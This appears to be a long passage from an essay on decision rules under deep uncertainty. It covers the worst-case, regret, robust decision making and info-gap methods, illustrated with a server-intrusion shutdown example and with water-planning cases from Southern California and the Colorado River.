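There is a danger in making the class too wide. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, examine what happens when an analyst searches a class for the worst prior given the data that came in. The answers can become brittle, meaning that they vary greatly within the class. Admitting only priors that gave the data a reasonable probability makes the answers robust, but if this requirement is strict, the data can no longer teach the analyst anything. So it makes sense to restrict the class to priors that someone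 would actually defend, though this is one more judgement. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* also covers ways to choose an action when several priors remain. (Whether a rational agent can leave it at a set of probabilities is a separate dispute.)

The regress of priors on priors can stop when further refinement could not gain enough to justify the time it takes. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) starts from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence cannot lower expected utility. It proves a counterpart for values, showing that under quite general conditions, pausing to refine one's values before choosing has positive expected utility. That would be a reason to keep refining forever if refinement were free, but it takes the managers' time and delays their choice while an intruder may be in the server.

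The company can cap the expected gain from further refinement without specifying another distribution. With the benefit and cost held at 80 and 20, and p averaging 0.22 within a range of 0.12 to 0.33, learning p is worth at most about 4.2. If the average is unsettled too, the cap rises to about 5, and widening the range to 0.05–0.50 as well raises it to 10. Once another round of elicitation would cost more than the cap, the company can stop and act on 0.22.

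## Which choice holds up across the plausible range?

To act on 0.22, the company has to believe that p averages 0.22, and its analysts may not be willing to claim that. Suppose they say only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.39. Shutting the server down could then gain anything from −15 to 19 compared with leaving it running. The company can still choose an action by using one of several rules that require only a range like this, not a distribution over it.

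### Judging actions by their worst case

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each action by its worst outcome. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler applied the idea to sets of probabilities. In their rule, a decision maker calculates each action's expected utility under every probability in the set, then chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

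The rule explains a common preference. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mix, and they have the same preference when betting on black. No single probability for the second urn explains both preferences, because red and black can't both be less likely than one half. But if the chance of red could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst case for either colour is 0.3, which is lower than the first urn's 0.5.

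The lowest expected gain from shutting down the server is −15, at p = 0.05. Leaving it running always counts as 0, so the worst-case rule favours leaving it running.

That answer depends on the original table's baseline of 0 for leaving the server running, however. The baseline doesn't affect expected-utility comparisons, but the worst-case rule may compare one action at p = 0.05 with another at p = 0.39. The benefit of 80 is net of the 20 for trouble, so a shutdown must prevent damage of 100. If an intruder left alone does exactly that much damage, the full outcomes are these:

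| | Intrusion | No intrusion | Expected utility | Lowest value in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Leave running | −100 | 0 | −100p | −39 |

Now the worst-case rule favours shutting down. If the intruder would do more damage than a shutdown can prevent, the excess lowers the value of both actions by the same amount, so the rule still favours shutting down.

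The full outcomes are the right ones to use because the rule is meant to limit how badly things can turn out, and the table of gains records no loss from a break-in. An analyst who reuses that table from an expected-utility calculation gets the opposite advice from the same facts.

Either way, the rule has the company act on one end of the range, as if p were 0.05 with the table of gains or 0.39 with the full outcomes. Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise that takes a weighted average of each action's best and worst cases. With the table of gains, the company should then shut the server down if the weight on the best case is above 15/34, or about 0.44. But someone has to supply this weight too, and the decision reverses if the weight crosses that threshold.

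### Minimising the largest regret

Under the minimax-regret rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, the company picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret is its shortfall from the best action in the same circumstances, so both tables give the same figures. The largest regret is 15 for shutting the server down, when p is 0.05, and 19 for leaving it running, when p is 0.39, so under this rule the company should shut it down.

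If an analyst then says that p might be as low as 0, the largest regret from shutting down rises to 20. This is more than the 19 for leaving the server running, so the company should now leave it running. The choice changes even though nobody has changed their mind about 0.22 or any other value between 0.05 and 0.39.

For any range from L to U that contains the threshold of 0.20,

largest regret from shutting down = 100(0.20 − L),

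largest regret from leaving the server running = 100(U − 0.20).

The first maximum regret is smaller when the midpoint of the range, (L + U)/2, is above 0.20. With two actions and a gain that is linear in p, minimax regret therefore gives the same choice as setting p to the midpoint. A range of 0.05 to 0.39 has a midpoint of 0.22, which is above the threshold, while a range of 0 to 0.39 has a midpoint of 0.195, which is below it. Starting from the range of 0.05 to 0.39, the choice reverses if the bottom falls below 0.01 or the top falls below 0.35, with the other end fixed.

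So the choice is still sensitive under these rules, but now to the endpoints of the range, which even experts often judge badly. An analyst who can't tell whether p is 0.22 or 0.19 is unlikely to know whether the lowest plausible value is 0.05 or 0.005.

Another problem with regret is that it depends on which other actions are on the list. Suppose someone suggests using the quiet night to run a software upgrade, which would be worth 15 if there is no intruder and −100 if there is. At p = 0.05 the upgrade is worth 9.25, so the regret from shutting down rises from 15 to 24.25. The largest regret from leaving the server running is still 19. The company wouldn't choose the upgrade, which could cause a regret of nearly 49, but adding it to the list changes the choice from shutting down to leaving the server running.

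### Robust Decision Making

All these rules take the list of actions as given. Robust Decision Making, or RDM, puts most of the work into improving it. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and their colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method around 2000 for problems of *deep uncertainty*, where people can list possible futures but can't say how likely they are. As Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes it, the aim is to make better decisions rather than better predictions. An analysis goes through a cycle:

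1. The people involved agree on their goals, the uncertain factors and a computer model of how things might unfold, and propose a plan.
2. Analysts run the plan through the model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors each time. Each combination is one future.
3. A statistical search finds the conditions that best separate the futures in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
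4. The planners add hedges, which are precautions they take now, and triggers, which are signs to watch for and steps to take if they appear.
5. The analysts run the revised plans over the futures and compare them. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the cycle continues until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy.

Analysts can bring in probabilities after they have compared the options. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, recount an early study by Robalino and Lempert that compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together, over 1,611 combinations of parameter values. Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was better for each pair of probabilities that someone might assign to severe climate damage and to markets departing from classical economic assumptions. The combination was better if both probabilities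 were moderate or large. This is another two-way threshold analysis, and readers must judge for themselves where the true probabilities lie.

### A water agency's plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 it planned to pump 75% more groundwater by 2025 and to recycle over six times as much wastewater. The agency was confident that the plan would work if the climate stayed the same, but it hadn't considered climate change. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how researchers tested the plan.

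The researchers combined projections from 21 climate models, which suggested that winter precipitation might rise by about 10% but was more likely to fall, by up to 20%. The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter, so the main analysis used 200 futures in which the climate became drier. These futures also differed in the cost of water, the pattern of urban growth, the behaviour of the groundwater and the agency's progress in carrying out its plan. For each future, the researchers simulated the cost of supplying water over 35 years plus the cost of any shortages. They counted a total above $3.75 billion as a failure, which was about 20% more than the plan would cost if all the agency's assumptions held.

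The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 futures. The statistical search found that failure was likely only if three things happened together: precipitation fell a lot, climate change sharply reduced imported supplies, and less rain seeped into the groundwater basin.

The researchers then tested eight revised plans. Four added measures immediately and never changed after that. The other four also had a trigger. If the five-year average of the agency's spare supply fell below a set level, the agency would capture more storm water and promote more efficient use. Adding only the trigger to the original plan cut the failures from about 120 to 30. Taking every available measure at the start eliminated almost all of them.

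A later paper on the same agency, *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change* (2010), reports that making the plan adaptive eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. Also expanding groundwater storage and speeding up recycling eliminated more than 80%. The simulation did not include the staff time and political goodwill that early action would take, so the agency would still need to decide how much of each to commit.

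Those figures are shares of a set of futures that the researchers chose, so "thirty failures out of 200" does not mean a 15% chance of failure. The count also depends on the $3.75 billion limit and ignores how far a future exceeds it. One future cost $5.3 billion, but it counts the same as one that is a dollar over the limit. The finding about the three conditions is more useful, because the agency can watch for them however likely it thinks they are.

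### Staging the server decision

The company can add a trigger too. Suppose the assistant leaves the server running for an hour, watches it closely, and shuts it down if it sees a second warning sign. Such a sign would appear in 80% of intrusions and 10% of harmless cases. The delay gives an intruder an hour, so a justified shutdown is now worth 70 instead of 80. The expected gain is

0.8 × 70p − 0.1 × 20(1 − p) = 58p − 2.

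| | p = 0.05 | p = 0.22 | p = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down now | −15 | 2 | 19 |
| Leave running | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watch, then decide | 0.9 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Watching is the best of the three for every p between about 0.03 and 0.43, so the company no longer needs to know where in the range p lies. Watching is therefore a *shared action*, one that is acceptable under every input in the plausible range. Lowering the bottom of the range to 0 would hardly matter, since the company's regret from watching would be at most 2.

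This depends on how good the trigger is. If the sign appeared in only 20% of intrusions, watching would gain 16p − 2, which is 1.5 at p = 0.22, and shutting down at once would be slightly better. A staged plan requires the company to estimate how reliably the assistant would notice an intrusion in time instead of how likely an intrusion is, which is an improvement if the company has tested its alarms.

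### The Colorado River

The US government now uses this method on a much larger scale. Its rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the main reservoirs on the Colorado River, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), part of the draft study for the new rules, tested each proposal in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. It measured a proposal's robustness as the percentage of futures in which the proposal met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month until 2060.

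The analysts also looked for the conditions under which each proposal failed. The Supply Driven proposal was likely to let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten years. The worst ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Unless the future is wetter than the recent past, the proposal will probably let the lake fall below that level.

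The Bureau avoided probabilities of failure because they can depend heavily on which flows the analysts assume. But a robustness score is also a percentage of the flows in a set, so it depends on that choice too. The Bureau replies that its set covers a much broader range and that it uses the scores only to rank the proposals. That helps, but a ranking can also reverse. If one proposal performs better in drought and another in floods, adding dry sequences to the set favours the first. This objection applies much less to the figure of 11.9 million acre-feet.

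The final study, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), added a staged plan and identified it as the preferred option. Within a ten-year framework, officials will normally set operating rules for two years at a time, and will consider further action if forecasts put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced the plan's adoption in August. The plan is staged partly because the river's future is uncertain and partly because the seven states that share the water had failed to agree on a long-term plan. Short intervals leave room for an agreement later.

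### Is "good enough in most futures" a sound rule?

Once the planners have improved their plans, they still have to choose one. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend a rule called robust satisficing: decide what outcome would be good enough, then pick the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. They argue that trying to maximise utility may be self-deceptive when the uncertainty is severe. (Ben-Haim's info-gap theory is a separate way to measure how wide the set is.)

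By contrast, the philosopher John Broome recommends basing climate policy on the best estimates one can make and maximising expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad think robustness is appealing because the policy that is best under someone's best guess may be catastrophic under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. They think the worst-case rule has a related fault, because it lets only the most extreme probabilities affect the choice. Suppose two tax policies do about equally well when markets work perfectly and about equally badly when they fail completely, but one does much better in between. That policy seems more robust, but the worst-case rule would reject it if it did even slightly worse when markets fail completely.

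However, saying that a policy does well under *more* of the probabilities requires a way to count them, and Mogensen and Thorstad worry that any such count is implicitly a probability distribution. In the server example, shutting down is better for every p above 0.20, which is 56% of the range from 0.05 to 0.39. But the analysts could equally well describe the range in terms of odds, as gamblers and statisticians often do. If equal steps in the logarithm of the odds count equally, shutting down is better on only 38% of the range, so the recommendation reverses even though the range and the threshold are the same.

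If the count is a probability distribution, the company also loses its reason for using the rule, because it could average over the distribution, as Savage pointed out. Equal weight on every value from 0.05 to 0.39 gives an average of 0.22, and by using that average the company would again be maximising expected utility.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer the defenders a reply. A probability distribution describes uncertainty about which member of a set is the true one. On one view of vague evidence, no member is true because the evidence supports only the whole range, so a measure of how much of the range favours an action isn't a probability. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is. RDM researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists. RDM studies also usually count futures rather than probabilities, and exactly one future will happen.

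The reply seems weak for the server. If p is the rate at which logins like tonight's turn out to be break-ins, then p has a true value that the company could learn from enough cases. The reply is more plausible for a one-off event with no record of similar cases.

A second dispute is about why one should count the probability distributions under which an option is good enough rather than those under which it is *best*. Herbert Simon's classic argument for satisficing, that searching for the best option takes too much effort, doesn't apply once the options are side by side. Mogensen and Thorstad instead defend the "good enough" test by treating each probability distribution as a voter. Counting the distributions under which an option is best is then like an ordinary election, where each voter backs one candidate, while counting those under which it is good enough is like approval voting, where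 each voter backs every acceptable candidate.

Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the mix wins. If someone splits the mix into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each may get 30%, and the tax wins an ordinary election with 40%. Under approval voting, most voters who accept one version will accept the other, so the split doesn't make the tax win. This matters because analysts can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

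The defence works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard, such as a minimum national income. RDM studies often define it as low regret, which brings back the problem with the software upgrade. Lempert, Popper and Bankes used regret because leaders want plans that won't look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters much less than keeping irrelevant options from influencing the choice. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, although regret would then be low. They also concede that approval voting may be worse than voting methods that need no standard of acceptability.

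Perhaps the best reply for RDM's defenders is to claim less for the method. Lempert and his colleagues have written that it "does not determine the best strategy" and instead reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. The water agency learned which three conditions threatened its plan and found a trigger that removed most of the failures, and neither result required a theory of how to count futures. This reply supports the method more than the rule. The track record doesn't settle the matter either, because the plans run for decades and, as Mogensen and Thorstad note, their long-run results aren't in yet.

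A company that adopts the rule must choose the standard, which here is a limit on expected cost. With the full outcomes, shutting the server down costs 20 whatever p is, and leaving it running costs 100p on average. If the limit is 25, shutting down is acceptable across the whole range, while leaving the server running is acceptable on only 59% of it. If the limit is 15, shutting down is never acceptable, while leaving the server running is acceptable on 29% of the range. The recommendation reverses as the limit passes 20, which is the manager's rough estimate of what an outage costs.

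## What does info-gap theory recommend, and is it sound?

The rules in the last section need a range for p, and their advice can change with its endpoints. Under info-gap theory, the company instead states the worst result it would accept, and an analyst works out how far p could be from 0.22 before each action falls short. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, presented the theory in a 2001 book. He meant it for decisions where nobody can supply probabilities or say how large the errors might be. He explained on the blog Integration and Implementation Insights (2019) that the gap in the name is between what you know and what you need to know to decide responsibly.

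### Robustness for the server

The analysis starts from a best estimate, here 0.22, and a family of nested sets that widen around it. The simplest family for the server is the ranges from 0.22 − h to 0.22 + h. Ben-Haim calls h the horizon of uncertainty. When h is 0, the range contains only the estimate, and when h is 0.05 it runs from 0.17 to 0.27. The company then sets a required level of performance, and

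robustness = the largest h at which the action meets the requirement everywhere in the range.

The theory recommends the action with the greatest robustness. The lowest expected gain from shutting down within a range is 2 − 100h, so its robustness for a required gain of r is (2 − r)/100. Leaving the server running always counts as a gain of 0.

| Required gain | Error tolerated by shutting down | Error tolerated by leaving it running |
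|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.07 | Any |
| 0 | 0.02 | Any |
| 1 | 0.01 | Fails outright |
| 2 | 0 | Fails outright |
| 3 | Fails outright | Fails outright |

The recommendation changes from leaving the server running to shutting it down when the requirement rises above 0, although the estimate stays the same. The fourth row illustrates Ben-Haim's general point that requiring the best result an estimate predicts leaves no margin for error in the estimate.

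A required gain of 0 means doing no worse than leaving the server running, so leaving it running always meets the requirement. The recommendation changes under the full outcomes from the last section, which include the damage from a break-in. If the company can bear an expected cost of 25, shutting down stays within that limit however large the error is, while leaving the server running does so only for errors up to 0.03. With these outcomes, leaving the server running is never the more robust choice, whatever cost limit the company sets.

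### When robustness curves cross

The curve of an action's robustness against the requirement never rises, because a stricter requirement leaves less room for error. The curves of two actions can cross if the action with the better predicted result also loses value faster as the error in the estimate grows.

Suppose the company has two other responses to the login. Moving the server's work to a spare machine is worth 88 if there is an intruder and −12 if there isn't. Blocking outgoing traffic is worth 48 if there is an intruder and −2 if there isn't. At p = 0.22 their expected gains are 10 and 9, and they fall by 1 and 0.5 for each 0.01 that p drops.

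| Required gain | Error tolerated by the spare machine | Error tolerated by blocking traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0 |

Info-gap theory recommends that the company block traffic if it needs a gain below 8 and use the spare machine if it needs more. The curves cross at an error of 0.02, which puts p at 0.20, the decision threshold where both actions gain 8. The curves always cross at the decision threshold when there is one uncertain input and both actions get steadily worse as it moves in the same direction.

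Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, thinks the choice should depend on what one needs. Suppose an innovation looks better than current practice but is much less certain, such as a new immunisation programme with unknown side effects. He would keep current practice if it reliably meets the need, and accept the innovation's extra uncertainty if current practice clearly doesn't.

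### Windfalls, and a contaminated aquifer

A second measure, opportuneness, is the smallest error in the estimate that would make some unexpectedly good result possible. Suppose the company would consider an expected gain of 10 a windfall. Shutting down could achieve that only if p were at least 0.30, an error of 0.08, and leaving the server running could never achieve it. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust actions, or giving up a little robustness when that makes a windfall much easier to reach.

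In *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, Harp and Vesselinov (2011) calculated both measures for a case based on a site at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A contaminant has soaked into the soil above an aquifer that supplies a town, and the laboratory must decide how much to remove. Removal is expensive and can expose workers to the contaminant. The uncertain input is the rate at which the remaining contaminant will reach the aquifer over time, so the estimate is a curve. Harp and Vesselinov measured error by the squared difference from that curve, added up over time, so one huge surge can count as much as many small ones.

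The concentration at a checkpoint 20 metres away had to stay below 25 kilograms per cubic metre, and a concentration of 5 counted as a windfall. Removing less than about 4% of the contaminant would break the limit even if the estimate was right. Removing 6% would meet the limit only for errors of up to 1% in the estimate, while removing half would meet it for errors of up to about 39%. With half removed, an error of about 39% in the favourable direction would also make the windfall possible. Removing about 76% would achieve the windfall if the estimate was right.

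Since removing more improves both measures, removing everything would look best on the curves alone. The laboratory would have to weigh the extra robustness against the cost, which the study left out, and judge whether a 39% error is likely. The 39% figure also depends on treating the speed of the groundwater and the model's other inputs as known.

### Is this the worst-case rule again?

Ben-Haim described info-gap theory in his books as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against it since 2006 and calls it "voodoo" decision theory. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) proves that info-gap theory is a special case of Wald's worst-case rule.

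The proof turns the robustness calculation into a game. The company picks an action and a horizon h, then an imaginary opponent picks the worst p within h of the estimate. The company scores h if the action still meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the company picks shutting down, with a required gain of 0. With a horizon of 0.01 it scores 0.01, but with a horizon of 0.03 it scores 0, because the opponent picks p = 0.19. Its best worst-case score for shutting down is 0.02, which is the robustness of that action. Picking the action and horizon with the best worst-case score is therefore the same as maximising robustness.

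Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the two rules can't be the same because they sometimes choose differently. Suppose the company knows that p is within 0.05 of 0.22. Blocking traffic then guarantees a gain of 6.5 and the spare machine guarantees 5, so the worst-case rule favours blocking traffic. But if the company needs a gain of 9, the spare machine is more robust, so the info-gap rule favours it. Ben-Haim grants that an observer could describe this as a worst-case choice by someone who believed p lay in a narrower range. But he argues that the company can't change its beliefs about the range just to make the guaranteed result acceptable.

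Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, show that under fairly mild conditions, the info-gap choice for a given requirement is also the worst-case choice for the horizon at which the best guaranteed result equals that requirement. A required gain of 9 corresponds to a horizon of 0.01, where both rules pick the spare machine.

Their own example is deciding how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250 when the probability that an animal is infected is unknown. Missing an infection costs 10 million units. If the expected cost must stay below 0.5 million, the most robust plan is to test two animals, which meets that limit for any infection probability up to about 0.02%. If the limit is 3 million, the most robust plan is to test ten, which meets it up to about 0.15%. An analyst using the worst-case rule would reach the same plans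 by starting from those infection probabilities instead of the cost limits.

So Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, but Ben-Haim is right that the two rules require different inputs. One needs a limit on the error, and the other needs a limit on how bad the result may be. The second is easier to supply when a regulator has already set it. The mathematical connection between the rules also helps with computation. In *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks*, Xiong, Boskos and colleagues (2026) plan how to run electricity networks by turning an info-gap model into a family of robust optimisation problems, a standard type of worst-case calculation.

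Gelman's *What is Info-Gap Theory?* prints a letter from David Fox, a statistician who had published work using the theory and suspected that it was really a Bayesian rule with an uninformative prior. Ben-Haim and Sniedovich, though opponents, both disagree with Fox. Ben-Haim says that his sets imply nothing about likelihood, not even that all values are equally likely. Sniedovich points out that a Bayesian applies one distribution to every action, whereas in a worst-case analysis each action can have its own worst value.

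### Searching around a poor estimate

Sniedovich's other main objection is that the analysis starts at the best estimate and stops at the first failure, even though Ben-Haim recommends the theory for cases where that estimate may be badly wrong. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, calls this method a reinvention of the *radius of stability*, a measure that dates from around 1960. The radius is how far an input can move from its nominal value, in any direction, before the system could become unstable. Engineers use it to check that a design can withstand small disturbances.

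A second theorem in Sniedovich's 2007 paper shows that robustness doesn't depend on the size of the total region of uncertainty, as long as the region extends a little beyond the first failure. With a required gain of 0, shutting down tolerates an error of 0.02 whether p could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.30 or from 0 to 1.

His example is an investor who divides her money between two assets and needs a final value of at least 10 per unit invested. If she estimates that the assets will be worth 16 and 14 per unit, the most robust plan is to put 60% in the first. If she estimates 20 for both, the most robust plan is to put half in each, and the robustness nearly doubles, from 7.2 to 14.1. If her estimates are only guesses, she has no reason to prefer one plan to the other.

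Stopping at the first failure can also favour the wrong action. Suppose some action reaches a gain of 0 only if p is between 0.17 and 0.27. Its robustness is 0.05, so it ranks above shutting down, whose robustness is 0.02, even though shutting down succeeds for every p from 0.20 to 1. The narrow action is sensible if the estimate of 0.22 is accurate to within 0.05. If p could be almost anything, the company seems to have little reason to prefer it.

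Ben-Haim accepts that a different best estimate will usually lead to a different decision. He denies that this makes the theory local, arguing that the sets keep expanding and that the analyst never assumes the estimate is right. In his 2012 reply to Sniedovich, he says that small robustness justifies confidence only near the estimate, while large robustness justifies it over a wide area. The analyst has to judge whether the robustness is small or large.

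This is a good answer when the robustness is large, but the analyst needs something to compare it with. For a required gain of 0, blocking traffic is acceptable as long as the estimate of 0.22 is off by no more than 0.18. The plausible range in the last section, 0.05 to 0.39, extends 0.17 on either side of the estimate, so blocking traffic is acceptable throughout and the quality of the estimate no longer matters. But the company needs its analysts' range to tell whether 0.18 is large, and with that range it could have checked the worst case directly.

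Ben-Haim also argues that the more robust action is often the more likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. In his simplest case, the result of one option is certain. For example, leaving the server running is sure to meet a required gain of 0 and miss a required gain of 1, so with either requirement the more robust option is at least as likely to succeed. Sniedovich replies that a theory without likelihoods can't rank actions by their chance of success, except in trivial cases.

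The argument holds in slightly more cases than that. The spare machine gains at least 5 if p is 0.17 or more, and blocking traffic does if p is 0.14 or more. Blocking traffic is therefore at least as likely as the spare machine to gain 5, whatever the distribution of p. The argument fails for the narrow action above, since shutting down succeeds at some values of p where the narrow action doesn't. It can also fail when several inputs are uncertain. Even where it holds, the action more likely to meet a requirement may not be the better one. For example, leaving the server running is certain to meet a requirement of 0, but it gives up an expected gain of 2.

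### How should the error be measured?

The philosopher Jan Sprenger sees a practical advantage in info-gap theory because it lets scientists start from their best model instead of averaging over many. He also has several doubts, quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). One is that the result probably depends on the metric used to measure distance from the estimate, and that even the standard texts often pass over this choice.

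Suppose the estimate of p is 0.22, one action fails if p is below 0.12, and another fails if p is above 0.34. If we measure error by subtraction, the first action tolerates an error of 0.10 and the second an error of 0.12, so the second is more robust. If we measure error by ratio, the first is more robust, because p would have to fall by a factor of 1.8 before the first action fails but rise by a factor of only 1.5 before the second does. The choice of metric doesn't change the ranking of the spare machine and blocking traffic, because both fail on the same side of the estimate.

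When there are several inputs, the earlier remedy of scaling each one by its standard error works only if the analyst knows roughly how wrong each input is. Nobody knows this under the severe uncertainty that Ben-Haim describes.

### Small errors near a usable estimate

The company's problem is easier than the ones Ben-Haim had in mind because the company has some reason to trust 0.22. It wants to know how much error in that estimate its choice can withstand. A search near the estimate answers that question, so the objection about locality doesn't apply. Sniedovich accepts this use of the method. In his 2007 paper he objects to presenting the results as if they covered the full uncertainty, not to analysing the neighbourhood of an estimate. The link to the worst-case rule isn't a problem either, since it bears on whether the theory is new, not on whether the calculation is right.

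The distance to reversal is the info-gap robustness of the preferred action when the requirement is zero regret, meaning that no other action would have done better. If the company allows a regret of up to 5, shutting down tolerates an error of 0.07 and leaving the server running tolerates 0.03. Shutting down is more robust for any limit below 80, because the estimate of 0.22 is above the threshold of 0.20. When the requirement is a limit on regret, the theory gives the same advice as acting on the estimate, and the company also learns how far off the estimate can be before the regret exceeds the limit.

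A required gain is harder to justify unless something outside the analysis fixes it, such as a contract or a safety limit. If a manager has to make one up, it becomes another elicited input. Raising it from 0 to 1 reverses the server decision, and few managers could say why they need a gain of 1 rather than 0.

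## Can a rational agent leave two options unranked?

Each rule in the last two sections needed an extra input from the company, such as the ends of a range or a required gain, and the rules often gave different answers. The company could instead accept that the evidence doesn't rank the two actions. If p could be anything from 0.05 to 0.39, shutting the server down is better at some probabilities in that range and worse at others, so the company has no settled preference. Differing values can have the same effect, since the two managers' figures for the cost of an outage also favour different actions.

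Defenders of this view represent a belief by a set of probabilities (a credal set) instead of a single number. They think thin evidence calls for a set no matter how much time or computing power one has. Elga (2010) rejects the view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It's hard to defend 54%, 18% or 91% as the chance that the next object is toothpaste. A range of 10% to 80% seems more reasonable.

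### Which actions stay open?

An action is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. The philosopher Isaac Levi made this test the first step of his theory of choice. The statistician Peter Walley's test, *maximality*, is more lenient because it rejects an action only if a single rival is better under every probability in the set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) notes that the tests always agree when there are two actions. Both tests allow the company to shut the server down or leave it running.

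They can differ when there are three actions. Suppose the company could also shut the server down for half the night, which would be worth 39 if there is an intruder and −11 if there isn't.

| Expected gain | p = 0.05 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down all night | −15 | 0 | 19 |
| Leave running | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shut down half the night | −8.5 | −1 | 8.5 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | −7.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

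The half-night shutdown is never the best action, so it isn't E-admissible. But it is maximal when the company considers only the first three actions, because neither of the other two is better throughout the range. The half-night shutdown is better than a full shutdown when p is below 0.18 and better than leaving the server running when p is above 0.22.

The last row is a good reason to prefer Levi's test. A coin toss between the other two actions is better by 1 than the half-night shutdown at every p. Troffaes proves that no such mixture can beat an E-admissible action at every probability in the set, and that the two tests agree once mixtures count as actions. In his example, a coin has a chance of heads between 0.28 and 0.70, and the worst-case rule picks a guaranteed payment of 2.35 from a list of six gambles. That payment is maximal but not E-admissible, and a mixture of two other gambles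 has an expected payoff of 2.40 whichever way the coin lands.

### How this differs from a tie

Suppose a shutdown also saves 1 in electricity. If the company had been indifferent, this bonus would make shutting down the better choice. With p between 0.05 and 0.39, the gain from shutting down now runs from −14 to 20 instead of −15 to 19, and both actions are still admissible. The bonus would have to exceed 15 for shutting down to be better throughout the range.

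Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses this insensitivity to small bonuses and penalties to distinguish a *preferential gap* from indifference. He lists four axioms that together imply expected utility theory. Informally, they are:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
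- Independence: giving both options the same chance of being replaced by a third doesn't change their order.
- Continuity: no option is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

An agent who prefers A to B only when A is better under every probability in the set gives up completeness but can keep the other three. One could restore completeness by counting A as at least as good as B whenever it is at least as good under *some* probability in the set. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) calls such preferences "justifiable", but they can violate transitivity. A shutdown would count as at least as good as leaving the server running, and leaving it running as at least as good as a shutdown with a bonus of 1, even though a shutdown without the bonus is worse than one with it.

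Actual choices may violate both axioms. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choice data with both violations and says nobody has yet tested a model that allows for both in the form economists usually use.

### Should higher stakes require more confidence?

The company may not have a single range for p. Its analysts might be fairly confident that p lies between 0.21 and 0.23, but very confident only that it lies between 0.05 and 0.39. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the larger the stakes, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it can play a role in the decision.

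For a minor server, the company could use the narrow range. The expected gain from shutting down is then between 1 and 3, so the assistant should shut it down. For a server whose values are all a thousand times larger, the company would use the wide range, which leaves the choice open. Expected utility theory gives the same advice in both cases, because the threshold is the same.

Scientists already attach confidence levels to some judgements, which suits this approach. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites an international assessment of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The assessment reports with high confidence that the figure is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C, but with only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. Under Hill's maxim, planners could rely on the 5°C limit for a minor decision, but perhaps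 not for one about a whole coastline.

Hill (2018) argues in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* that the approach meets the usual standards for rational belief and choice better than other prominent non-Bayesian models. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a single decision. If the company considers a thousand minor servers one at a time, it uses the narrow range and shuts each one down. If it sets one policy for all thousand, the stakes are a thousand times larger and the choice is open, though the evidence and the actions are the same. When all the decisions depend on the same uncertain p, the company should probably judge the stakes for the whole group, since an error in p would affect every server.

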